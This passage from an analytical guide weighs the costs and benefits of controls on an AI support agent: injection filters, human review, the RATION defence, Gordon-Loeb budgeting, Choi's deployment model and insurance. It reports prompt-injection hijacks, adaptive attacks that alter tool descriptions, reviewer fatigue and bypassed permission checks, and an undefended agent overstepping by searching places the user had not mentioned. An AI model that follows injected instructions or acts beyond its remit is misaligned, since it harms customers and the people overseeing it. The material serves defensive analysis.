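Only the last row differs, so testing each layer alone can't reveal the overlap. A layer's contribution is the number of extra attacks that succeed when testers remove it from the full stack. In the independent case, removing the filter raises the number of successful attacks from 2 to 10, so the filter prevents 0.08 hijacks a year, which is worth $42,000. With complete overlap, removing it changes nothing. Testers could usually tell these two cases apart with 100 attacks, but would need more attacks to detect smaller differences.

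Testers should remove one layer at a time and test again after each removal. If two filters catch exactly the same attacks, removing either one alone has no effect, but a company that dropped both because of that result would lose all the protection they provided.

A layer's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how much risk it removes when added to other layers. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. Across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the original rules caught a total of 86 harmful actions that the groups had missed, while adding the fourth judge instead caught 22.

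The test should count completed harm, not blocked messages. On Alotaibi and Ahmed's second model, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but made almost no difference to which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Similarly, 49 of the 50 hostile emails the support agent receives each year fail without any added control, so a filter could block 40 of the 50 and still miss the one that would succeed.

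Testers also need to decide whether a case counts as stopped when a control refers it to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions if referrals counted as stopped, and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. If the support agent's filter sends doubtful emails to the same staff who review replies, the company can't count those emails as stopped by the filter and then count them again as stopped by the staff.

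The company should also run ordinary mail through the full stack, because layers can combine to reject legitimate work. Together, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, whereas the separate tests had predicted 60. No safeguard had refused 23 of those requests on its own. Refusals on that scale would eliminate most of the agent's benefit.

Human review is the hardest layer to test, since people pay more attention when they know a test is under way. The company could mix harmful drafts into the normal queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, and intercept any they approve. Until it has results from such a test, a cautious estimate would assume that the two layers together work no better than the better one alone, which gives 0.1 hijacks a year in the example. Even that estimate assumes reviewers don't become less careful because they trust the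 filter.

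## What the agent is worth, what controls cost, and when to review an action

The filter and the reviewers in the example both prevent losses, but both cost money and can make the agent less useful. Whether a control is worth buying depends on how much loss it would prevent beyond what the other controls already prevent. But the company should first check its estimate of the agent's benefit, because an inflated saving makes almost any deployment look worthwhile.

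### How much of the saving is real

The invented saving of 4 dollars an email equals six minutes of staff time at 40 dollars an hour. Over 500,000 emails, that is 50,000 hours, or the work of nearly 30 full-time employees. The company saves 2 million dollars only if it pays for that many fewer hours or finds equally valuable work for the people it frees. If the same staff stay and have less to do, the company saves nothing and still pays the model fees.

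Many companies seem to benefit less directly. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer-service leaders and found that only 20 per cent had cut staff because of AI, while 55 per cent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. The second group saves money by avoiding new hires, which is possible only if the volume of work is growing. Savings can also arrive slowly. In a later Gartner survey (2026), 63 per cent of service leaders were reducing frontline staff gradually as people left. Some savings may not last, since Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027.

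*Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, by Mills, describes a survey of 2,005 executives by Genpact, a services company. Although 79 per cent had agents in production, on average only 49 per cent of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. The obstacle they named most often was difficulty using the freed time. These are the executives' own assessments, and 49 per cent is a share of projects, not of the money expected from each one. The result is still a good reason to repeat the calculation with half the benefit. If the benefit were 1 million dollars, the support agent with its filter would be worth 835,000 dollars a year after expected hijack losses, which is still better than the old way of answering mail.

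The best way to correct an inflated estimate is to measure results. Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that Adobe, Salesforce and two other large companies got more from fewer, better-targeted deployments and strict measurement of outcomes. For the support agent, a sensible measure is the cost of each customer problem solved. Counting replies would credit the agent twice when a customer writes again because the first answer was wrong.

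### Comparing the agent with other ways to do the work

Suppose ordinary software could answer the simplest 40 per cent of emails from templates and cost 100,000 dollars a year to run. It would save 700,000 dollars net, and no hidden instruction could hijack it. The agent with its filter is worth 1,835,000 dollars on the original estimate, about 1.1 million dollars more than the templates. The agent would be worth less than the templates if it achieved less than 43 per cent of its expected saving and the templates achieved all of theirs.

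Coding agents have probably made this alternative cheaper. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. A company can use an agent to write and test a program, then give only the program access to customer records.

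Refusing to deploy the agent also has a cost if it drives staff to unapproved tools, and Clinton blames slow approval for most use of such tools. If staff ran one email in 20 through them, with the same expected loss per email as the agent without controls, the expected loss would be about 26,000 dollars a year, much less than the saving the company would give up by refusing.

### What a control costs

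Licences and wages are the easiest costs to see. In the example, reviewing every reply for 30 seconds takes 4,167 hours, which costs 167,000 dollars at 40 dollars an hour. The filter costs 60,000 dollars a year, or 12 cents an email, but a company with a tenth of the mail would pay 1.20 dollars an email for the same licence. Fixed costs like this may partly explain why Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, but only 22 per cent from smaller ones.

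Controls also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

Delay is harder to price. The agent can answer at three in the morning, but a reply that needs approval waits until a reviewer is at work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of how much waiting for approval slows programmers. In auto mode, a classifier checks the coding agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. The comparison was not controlled, and the keenest adopters may have been more productive anyway.

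Each false alarm costs the support company 4 dollars, because an employee has to answer the email that the filter wrongly held back. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would cost 20,000 dollars a year. At 18 per cent, false alarms would cost the company as much as it gains from the filter.

A control can also stop the agent from doing work it used to do. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 defences against prompt injection with the paper's own defence, on tasks that included customer-service work such as refunds and order changes. The table applies some of the customer-service results to the example, on the assumption that the support agent's saving is proportional to the tasks it completes and its hijacks are proportional to the attacks that succeed. The table leaves out the price of the defence.

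| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Yearly loss prevented | Yearly saving given up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 94.4% | – | – | – |
| Tool Filter (fixes the set of tools in advance) | 10.9% | 41.9% | $384,000 | $1,112,000 | −$728,000 |
| DataSentinel (detects injections) | 11.9% | 60.0% | $371,000 | $729,000 | −$358,000 |
| PI Detector (detects injections) | 16.8% | 85.0% | $308,000 | $199,000 | +$109,000 |
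| DRIFT (checks actions against a changing policy) | 13.9% | 89.4% | $345,000 | $106,000 | +$239,000 |
| RATION | 4.0% | 92.5% | $473,000 | $40,000 | +$433,000 |

Tool Filter blocks more attacks than PI Detector or DRIFT, but the company would be far worse off with it than with no defence, because the agent could no longer do most of its job. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would miss this. The dollar figures are illustrative, since the benchmark's attacks succeeded about 20 times as often as those in the example. RATION's two-point loss of usefulness is within the margin of error.

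### Reviewers who approve without looking

The example assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of hijacks in 30 seconds each. Recent experiments suggest that this is optimistic.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions an agent proposed. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four displays. The most elaborate display linked the proposed action to the earlier steps that made it harmful. For example, a file might look fine until the reviewer learns that the agent built it from data the user had said not to share.

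The table uses these results to price reviewing every reply when the company has no filter. The last column also subtracts $4 for each good reply that a reviewer rejects.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Net gain from review | Net gain after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16 s | 45% | 8% | $146,000 | −$21,000 |
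| Exact details of the action | 23 s | 57% | 10% | $168,000 | −$33,000 |
| Details and a full log | 39 s | 68% | 13% | $140,000 | −$110,000 |
| Details and linked history | 33 s | 76% | 14% | $214,000 | −$70,000 |

Better information helped people catch more unsafe actions, but they took longer and refused more harmless ones. The advantage of the linked history over the full log is uncertain, because the range of plausible differences includes zero. The refusal rates are probably much higher than they would be with a real mailbox, because half the requests were unsafe and anyone who notices that will become suspicious. In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people refuse 3 per cent of permission requests.

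People who rarely see dangerous actions seem to catch a smaller share of them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is closer to the support company's situation than six in 12. Without a filter, its reviewers would see one hijack in 500,000 replies.

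If reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent of hijacks, reviewing every reply would lose the company about 95,000 dollars a year. Without a filter, review pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least 32 per cent of hijacks.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Some users stop looking at requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

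Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 60 per cent of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants. All seven overreaching actions were among the ten, and participants blocked 54 per cent of them. The seven included buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, which some participants may have wanted.

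Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse, blocking about 40 per cent. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. A company that writes rules for its agent should therefore settle as many cases as it can with a yes or no.

### Two controls that are each worth buying, but not together

The results below use the example's original figures and assume independent failures and 90 per cent detection by reviewers. They cover only hijacks and include no charge for rare large losses.

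| Controls | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Net gain over no controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $525,000 | – |
| Filter | $60,000 | $105,000 | $360,000 |
| Review of every reply | $167,000 | $52,500 | $306,000 |
| Filter and review of every reply | $227,000 | $10,500 | $288,000 |

Either control is a good purchase by itself, but buying both is worse than buying either one. Once the filter is in place, only 105,000 dollars of expected loss remains, and review would prevent 94,500 of it at a cost of 167,000. Even if the reviewers caught every hijack, they would prevent less loss than the company pays them in wages. If the company starts with review, adding the filter prevents 42,000 dollars of expected loss at a cost of 60,000. A control's marginal value is the loss it prevents when the others are already working, and the company should compare that amount with the control's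 price.

If both controls tend to miss the same hijacks, the case against buying both is stronger, because the second control would prevent even less. But above about 1.8 hijacks a year, enough would get past the filter to justify the cost of full review as well. If hijacks happen less than once in seven years, even the filter costs more than the losses it prevents. Both rates are well inside the range of estimates for this agent, so a better estimate of the hijack rate could change what the company buys.

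These sums leave out the ordinary mistakes that review can catch, such as a reply that contains another customer's record, which the filter does not stop. If reviewers caught 45 such replies a year, and each would have cost more than about 1,200 dollars, review alone would be better than the filter alone. Adding full review to the filter would be justified only if each mistake would have cost more than about 1,600 dollars.

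### When to review a single action

The company doesn't have to review either everything or nothing. It can apply the same comparison to each reply:

**review if chance of harm × cost of the harm × chance that the reviewer stops it > cost of the review**

A thirty-second review costs 33 cents in reviewer time. Without a filter, the average reply carries an expected loss of 1.05 dollars, and review prevents 95 cents of it, so review is worthwhile. With the filter, the expected loss is 21 cents and review prevents 19 cents of it, which is less than the review costs. The cost of a review should also include delay and the chance of refusing a good reply. If reviewers wrongly refused 3 per cent of replies, that would add 12 cents per review.

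These are averages, and some replies are much riskier than others. Suppose staff review only the riskiest tenth, or 50,000 replies, at a cost of 16,700 dollars a year. If this stops 70 per cent of the hijacks that pass the filter, it prevents 73,500 dollars of loss, a net gain of about 57,000. The filter and this review together gain about 417,000 dollars, more than any option in the table. With these detection rates, the combination gains more than the other options at any hijack rate between about one every four and a half years and seven a year, so the choice depends much less on the exact rate.

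This depends on picking the right tenth of replies. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the hijacks they see, the selected replies must contain 78 per cent of all hijacks for review to stop 70 per cent. A random tenth would contain 10 per cent and prevent less than 10,000 dollars of loss, which wouldn't cover the reviewers' wages. The reviewers also have to pay attention. If they see 78 per cent of the hijacks, they need to catch about one in five of those to cover their cost, and Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations of tired reviewers, sending fewer requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Its fatigue settings are assumptions, and the best policy differed between settings.

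Nobody can estimate the chance of a hijack for each reply as precisely as the rule seems to require. If a hijack costs 525,000 dollars, review pays once the chance exceeds about one in 1.4 million. The possible cost is much easier to judge. A reply that quotes the returns policy and contains no customer data can do little harm. If it could cost at most 1,000 dollars, review would pay only if the chance of harm exceeded one in 2,700. The company could start by reviewing replies that contain personal data, promise money or change an account.

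A rule that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?*, splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when the policy had such a limit. Reviewing a trace (the log of an agent's steps) would show the pattern, though perhaps too late to stop the payments.

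### How RATION budgets risk during a task

RATION, which researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and two universities published in October 2026, sets limits for a whole task as well as for single actions. It measures its budget in three separate counts rather than in dollars: all tool uses, tool uses that change data or contact a third party, and tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

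Before a task starts, a language model extracts any explicit limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of 200 dollars per transfer or a total of three emails. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. That category supplies a list of permitted tools and a threshold for each of the three counts, normally the level that 95 per cent of the past tasks did not exceed.

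Ordinary software then checks every action the agent proposes. It blocks any action that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. When a count exceeds its threshold, the software holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires it. The threshold then rises by half, and the agent may propose the same action again.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. They set its thresholds using four-fifths of the tasks, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every task. On the hardest benchmark, which spans 14 kinds of work, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time without a defence and 16.5 per cent with RATION. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only slightly, from 80.7 to 80.4 per cent. In one part of this benchmark, the agent used about a third more tokens with RATION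 than without it.

On the other three benchmarks, attacks succeeded at most 1.4 per cent of the time, but those tests used the older GPT-4.1. On two of the three, attacks on GPT-5.4 with no defence succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time or less, which left too few successes for a useful comparison. A control's marginal value depends on the model as well as on the other controls, so a company using GPT-5.4 would have gained almost nothing from RATION against those attacks.

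Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. On one benchmark, they cut the attack success rate from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent. Adding the tool list reduced it to 5.9 per cent, and adding the thresholds reduced it to 1.4. On the telecoms tasks, the thresholds made no difference to the attack success rate. They may be more useful when an agent oversteps without being attacked. In 12 tasks where a web page was missing, the undefended agent did something unsafe in 83 per cent of runs, often by searching places the user hadn't mentioned, while the agent with RATION never did anything unsafe.

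When the researchers let an automated attacker adapt to RATION on the telecoms tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4 to as much as 15.7 per cent. Every successful attack involved altered descriptions of the agent's tools. RATION's design relies on nobody being able to tamper with these descriptions, and protecting them reduced the rate to 1.2 per cent. On customer-service tasks, RATION reduced successful attacks by 90 per cent for GPT-5.4 but by only 54 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

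The support company couldn't use RATION as it stands, because the system takes its explicit limits from the user's request and assumes the request is trustworthy. For a support mailbox, the request is an email from a stranger, so the company would have to write the limits itself. For example, it could allow replies only to the address on file.

Du and colleagues suggest referring unusual cases to a person, so the thresholds could help choose which replies to review. With three thresholds at the 95 per cent level, between 5 and 15 per cent of ordinary emails would exceed at least one, and checking them would cost about 8,000 to 25,000 dollars a year. But a hijacked agent could disclose a customer's record in a single reply without using more tools than usual, so the company would still need to select replies by what they contain and where they are sent.

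## How much to spend on security and how widely to deploy

The support company chose between a filter and reviewers by comparing what each would cost and prevent. Economists have studied security budgets more generally, and their best-known result caps spending at about 37 per cent of the expected loss. That cap holds only under certain conditions, which controls on agents don't always meet. A newer model also covers how widely to use AI.

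### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability. *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the vulnerability to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they call the breach function. The firm wants to maximise:

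**net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

They assume that each extra dollar lowers the vulnerability, but by less than the dollar before did. Enough money can bring it close to zero, but never to zero. They also assume that the firm cares only about average losses and can't change how often attackers try.

Under these assumptions, the firm should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This is the first-order condition:

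**−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1**

The amount of spending this implies depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb solved the problem for two classes of function, *v* ÷ (*az* + 1)^*b* and *v*^(*az* + 1), where *a* and *b* measure how productive the spending is. In both classes, the best spending is always below 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. In the first class with *b* equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 per cent.

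The second class shows where 1/e comes from. For any given vulnerability, each extra dollar removes the same proportion *k* of the remaining loss, so an expected loss of *E* falls to *E* × e^(−*kz*) after *z* dollars. The firm stops when the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of loss, which happens when the remaining loss is 1/*k*. Reaching that point costs ln(*kE*) ÷ *k*, or ln(*kE*) ÷ (*kE*) as a share of the original loss. That share peaks at 1/e, when *kE* equals e. It is lower with less productive controls because further spending soon stops being worthwhile, and lower with more productive ones because the firm needs less money to reach the stopping point.

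The support agent's expected loss from hijacks is $525,000 a year, so the ceiling is about $193,000. The filter and full review each cost less than the ceiling, but together they cost $227,000, or 43 per cent of the expected loss. This agrees with the earlier finding that the company shouldn't buy both.

However, a purchase below the ceiling isn't necessarily worthwhile. At 1.5 hijacks a year, the ceiling would be about 290,000 dollars, but the filter alone would still be better than the filter with full review. The best budget can also be far below the ceiling. If every 60,000 dollars spent cut the remaining loss by 80 per cent, and the company could buy protection in any amount, it should spend about 99,000 dollars, or 19 per cent of the expected loss.

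*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, recommends comparing each additional amount spent with the loss it prevents. In one hypothetical example, a firm has a 60 per cent chance of a breach that would cost 80 million dollars, so its expected loss is 48 million. The first million spent on security prevents 36 million of that loss, the second 6.7 million, the third 2.3 million and the fourth 1.1 million. A fifth would prevent only 0.6 million, so the firm stops at 4 million, or 8 per cent of the expected loss. The firm has to estimate how much loss each million prevents, which is harder than using a fixed percentage but much more useful.

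### When the 37 per cent ceiling fails

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the ceiling to controls on agents' actions and concludes that spending more than a third of the expected harm on a programme is over-insuring. This is too strong, because the ceiling depends on how risk falls as spending rises.

Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the ceiling holds if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A firm meets this condition if its layers of control fail independently, it buys the best-value layers first, and it can buy any fraction of a layer. The last requirement is unrealistic for many controls, such as filters, that are sold only whole.

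Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied to every breach function that fits their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't. The counterexample starts from the function *v*(1 − *z*/*B*)^*k*, where *B* is a budget that would eliminate the risk. The best amount to spend can reach 44 per cent of the expected loss when *k* is 3, and can approach 50 per cent as *k* falls towards 2. A small change to the end of the curve keeps the risk above zero, which brings the function within Gordon and Loeb's assumptions without changing the result. If the curve can be slightly less smooth than they required, the best amount to spend can approach 100 per cent of the expected loss.

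Hausken published the first counterexamples in 2006 by dropping the assumption of diminishing returns. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) explains that Hausken's functions included straight lines and S-shaped curves. With some of them, a small rise in vulnerability can make the best level of spending jump instead of rising smoothly. The paper also cites a review which concluded that the true shape is an empirical question and that many candidate shapes would justify spending above the ceiling.

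If the company has people review a random share of the support agent's replies, each additional percentage point costs about 1,670 dollars and stops the same number of hijacks. Suppose there were only one hijack every two years on average and no filter were available to buy. The expected loss would be 262,500 dollars a year. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of hijacks, reviewing every reply would prevent about 236,000 dollars of that loss and cost 167,000 dollars. The review would be worth buying even at 64 per cent of the expected loss, but a company that followed the 37 per cent rule would spend no more than 97,000 dollars.

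A company might also have good reason to exceed the ceiling because its expected loss is incomplete. The 525,000 dollars, for example, excludes ordinary mistakes. If the agent sent 50 wrong records a year and each cost 2,000 dollars to correct, the relevant loss would be 625,000 dollars and the ceiling about 230,000, just above the price of the filter and full review. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, and they note that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more. Losses borne by outsiders can further raise the amount of spending that is best for society.

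Attackers may also respond to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models both sides and finds that a rational firm may spend up to the full potential loss from a breach. Assuming a fixed number of attacks looks doubtful for the support agent, since criminals who learn that its replies can be exploited will probably send more hostile emails.

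Finally, some controls last for years. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, while Krutilla and colleagues treat security as an asset that wears out gradually. If the breach function is from the first class, with *b* equal to 1 and *a* set so that a one-year budget reaches its maximum of 25 per cent of the expected loss, the support company would spend 131,000 dollars and halve its expected loss. If the same protection lost only 20 per cent of its value each year and the company required a 5 per cent return, it should maintain about 394,000 dollars' worth of protection. The yearly cost would be about 98,000 dollars, and the expected loss would fall by three-quarters. A company should therefore compare a year's losses with the yearly cost of a lasting control, such as a redesigned permission system, rather than its purchase price.

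The ceiling is still useful for deciding when to question a budget. If a proposed budget exceeds 37 per cent of the expected loss, its supporters should be able to explain why.

### Choosing deployment and security together

Gordon and Loeb found that a firm may do best to spend nothing on protecting very vulnerable information, because spending barely reduces the risk. In one example from their second class of breach probability functions, with a potential loss of 400,000 dollars, security spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 per cent. A company whose agent is too easy to hijack for security spending to be worthwhile can use it less instead.

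Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Its profit is:

**profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α ÷ (α + d)] × λαθ − d**

The firm chooses the first two of these quantities and takes the other three as given:

- **α** is the scope of deployment, an index of how widely the firm uses AI.
- **d** is spending on security, such as monitoring, detection and incident response.
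- **θ** is the capability of the AI.
- **μ** is readiness, meaning how well the firm has organised its work to benefit from AI.
- **λ** is loss severity, which is higher when the firm is worse at containing a breach.

The first term is the value of deployment, and the second is the cost of reorganising work, which grows faster than deployment does. The third is the chance of a breach, α ÷ (α + *d*), times the damage, λαθ. Wider deployment therefore raises both the chance of a breach and the damage. All the quantities are on abstract scales, so the company can't enter 525,000 dollars directly as the severity.

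To solve the model, hold deployment fixed and find the best security spending. An extra unit of spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα² ÷ (α + *d*)². Setting the two equal gives:

**d = α × (√(λθ) − 1)**

This applies when λθ is greater than 1. Below that, security spending costs more than it saves, so the firm spends nothing. With the best spending in place, the chance of a breach is 1 ÷ √(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the security spending gives a total burden of α × (2√(λθ) − 1), and profit becomes:

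**profit = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)] × α − α²/2**

One more unit of deployment adds the amount in square brackets and subtracts α. Profit is therefore highest when the two are equal:

**best deployment = capability + readiness + 1 − 2 × √(loss severity × capability)**

The following results are for a severity of 4 and a readiness of 5.

| Capability | Best deployment | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Profit |
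|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 17% | 4.5 |

A firm that moves from capability 1 to capability 4 should deploy AI less widely, even though the new system is better and the chance of a breach is lower. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. The firm would do better to keep the old system, since the upgrade cuts its profit from 4.5 to 2. Upgrading raises its profit only if the new system has a capability above 9.

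The paradox arises because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more authority, such as wider access to data and more freedom to act. Greater capability therefore increases the potential damage as well as the value. With a severity of 4, a small improvement at capability 1 adds twice as much to the security burden of each unit of deployment as it adds to the value. The two effects balance when capability equals severity, here at 4, and beyond that the value grows faster. With a severity of 1, better AI never reduces the best level of deployment, which stays at 5 up to capability 1, then rises to 6 at capability 4 and 9 at capability 9.

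The two models are consistent. With deployment fixed, Choi's breach function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first class with *b* equal to 1, so the best security budget is at most 25 per cent of the loss expected with no security spending. In the table, the shares are 25, 19 and 14 per cent. A firm could therefore set the right security budget for its present deployment and still be deploying too widely.

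### Does authority grow with capability?

The size of the paradox depends on how fast authority grows with capability. Choi tests this by replacing θ in the damage term with θ^γ. When γ is 1, authority grows in proportion to capability, and when γ is 0, it doesn't grow. The table shows the best deployment for three values of γ, again with severity 4 and readiness 5.

| Capability | Authority grows in proportion (γ = 1) | Authority grows with the square root (γ = 0.5) | Authority stays fixed (γ = 0) |
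|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 8.1 | 11 |

The paradox disappears over this range even at the square-root rate. A firm can avoid the paradox without freezing its agents' permissions, provided their authority grows much more slowly than their capability.

Choi's model covers only firms that give more capable agents more authority. Choi says this condition fails when a firm limits each system to the access its task requires. Surveys suggest that many firms don't limit access this way. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74 per cent of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22 per cent applied access controls consistently. These figures don't show that more capable agents get more excess access. Choi acknowledges this and says that no existing dataset records how authority varies with capability.

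The assumption is plausible when a company adopts a better model to give it bigger jobs. It is less plausible for a routine upgrade, where the company replaces the model but leaves the permissions unchanged. For example, moving a support agent to a newer model doesn't give it access to more customer records.

Newer models can also be harder to hijack, which Choi's model leaves out. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded less than a fortieth as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. If that improvement carried over to a company's own agent, the average cost of a hijack would have to rise more than fortyfold before the upgrade increased expected losses. Choi mentions other omissions, including defensive AI, which would weaken the paradox, and attackers who become more capable, which would strengthen it.

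The industry examples are not direct evidence of the paradox. Choi assigns the worldwide average cost of a data breach a severity of 1 and scales each industry against it, which puts retail at 0.71 and healthcare at 2. The paradox requires a severity above 1, so the choice of scale guarantees that every industry with above-average breach costs qualifies. Choi describes the figures as illustrations and says that the thresholds depend on the scaling. A direct test would track how widely firms with high potential losses and weak access controls deploy AI as it improves. If their deployment rose steadily, the paradox would not describe them.

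The model shows that buying a better AI model and widening its permissions are separate decisions, and that wider permissions can cancel the benefit of the upgrade. It can't establish that a company should deploy less.

### Spending on detection or limiting authority

In Choi's model, detection and monitoring are part of *d*, which makes a breach less likely. Narrow permissions, separated data and containment reduce the damage from a breach by lowering λ. These two kinds of control have very different effects on how widely a firm can deploy.

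The firm at capability 4 deploys at 2 and spends 6 on security. Doubling that spending would cut its expected loss from 8 to about 4.6, so the firm would spend another 6 to save 3.4. Lowering the severity from 4 to 1 would raise the best deployment from 2 to 6 and profit from 2 to 18, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 16 for that change. Choi's main model doesn't include the price of better containment. An appendix shows that a firm may reasonably leave some of the gap open if each further improvement costs more than the last.

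Limiting the agent's authority also reduces how much is worth spending on detection. The earlier cap of 2 million dollars on the cost of a hijack lowers the expected loss to about 326,000 dollars. Where Gordon and Loeb's conditions hold, their ceiling on spending for filters and reviewers then falls from 193,000 dollars to about 120,000.

Narrower authority can make the agent less useful. Choi leaves this out of the fixed-authority case by assuming that a better model delivers its full value with the old permissions. Suppose a new model would save the support company another 200,000 dollars a year if it could also issue refunds, but that permission would double the average cost of a hijack to 1.05 million. Without the filter, the expected loss would rise by 525,000, so the company would be 325,000 worse off. With the filter, the loss would rise by only 105,000, for a net gain of 95,000. If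 the new model would save an extra 120,000 with the old permissions just by answering better, that would exceed the 95,000 gain, so the company should upgrade the model and leave refunds to staff.

The company can decide in the same way which types of email the agent should handle. Without controls, the saving on an average email is about four times the expected hijack loss, so staff should handle any type that saves the usual amount but carries more than about four times the average risk. With the filter, that threshold rises to about 19 times the average. Requests to change the address on an account might exceed even that, because a hijacker who redirects a customer's mail can do harm long after the agent has replied.

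## Insuring against what an agent does

A company still bears the losses that its controls don't prevent. Insurance moves part of those losses to an insurer in return for a yearly premium. The decision to deploy then also depends on the insurer's price for part of the residual risk and on the controls the insurer requires the company to keep.

### What a policy pays and what it leaves

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a common payout structure. The insurer pays an agreed share of the loss above a deductible, up to a limit. The company bears the deductible, its share of the loss above the deductible, and everything beyond the limit.

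Suppose the support company runs its filter, which leaves 0.2 hijacks a year and an expected loss of $105,000. It buys a hypothetical policy that covers the part of each hijack's loss between a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Average per hijack | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the deductible | Company | $68,000 | $13,600 |
| Between deductible and limit | Insurer | $343,000 | $68,500 |
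| Beyond the limit | Company | $114,000 | $22,900 |

The median hijack costs $100,000, so the insurer would pay nothing for half of hijacks. It would also pay nothing for the agent's ordinary mistakes if each costs a few thousand dollars.

The premium has to be more than $68,500 because it also covers the insurer's staff, its profit and the capital it holds against bad years. If the premium is $110,000, the company pays $41,500 a year more than it gets back on average. The policy is worth buying only if it lowers the company's charge for rare large losses by more than $41,500 a year. A company that could easily absorb a $5 million loss should probably do without it.

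### Silent cover, exclusions and new policies

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that in March 2026 over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that didn't mention AI. This unintended cover is known as silent coverage. The insurer hasn't priced the risk, and the company may not learn whether the policy pays until it makes a claim.

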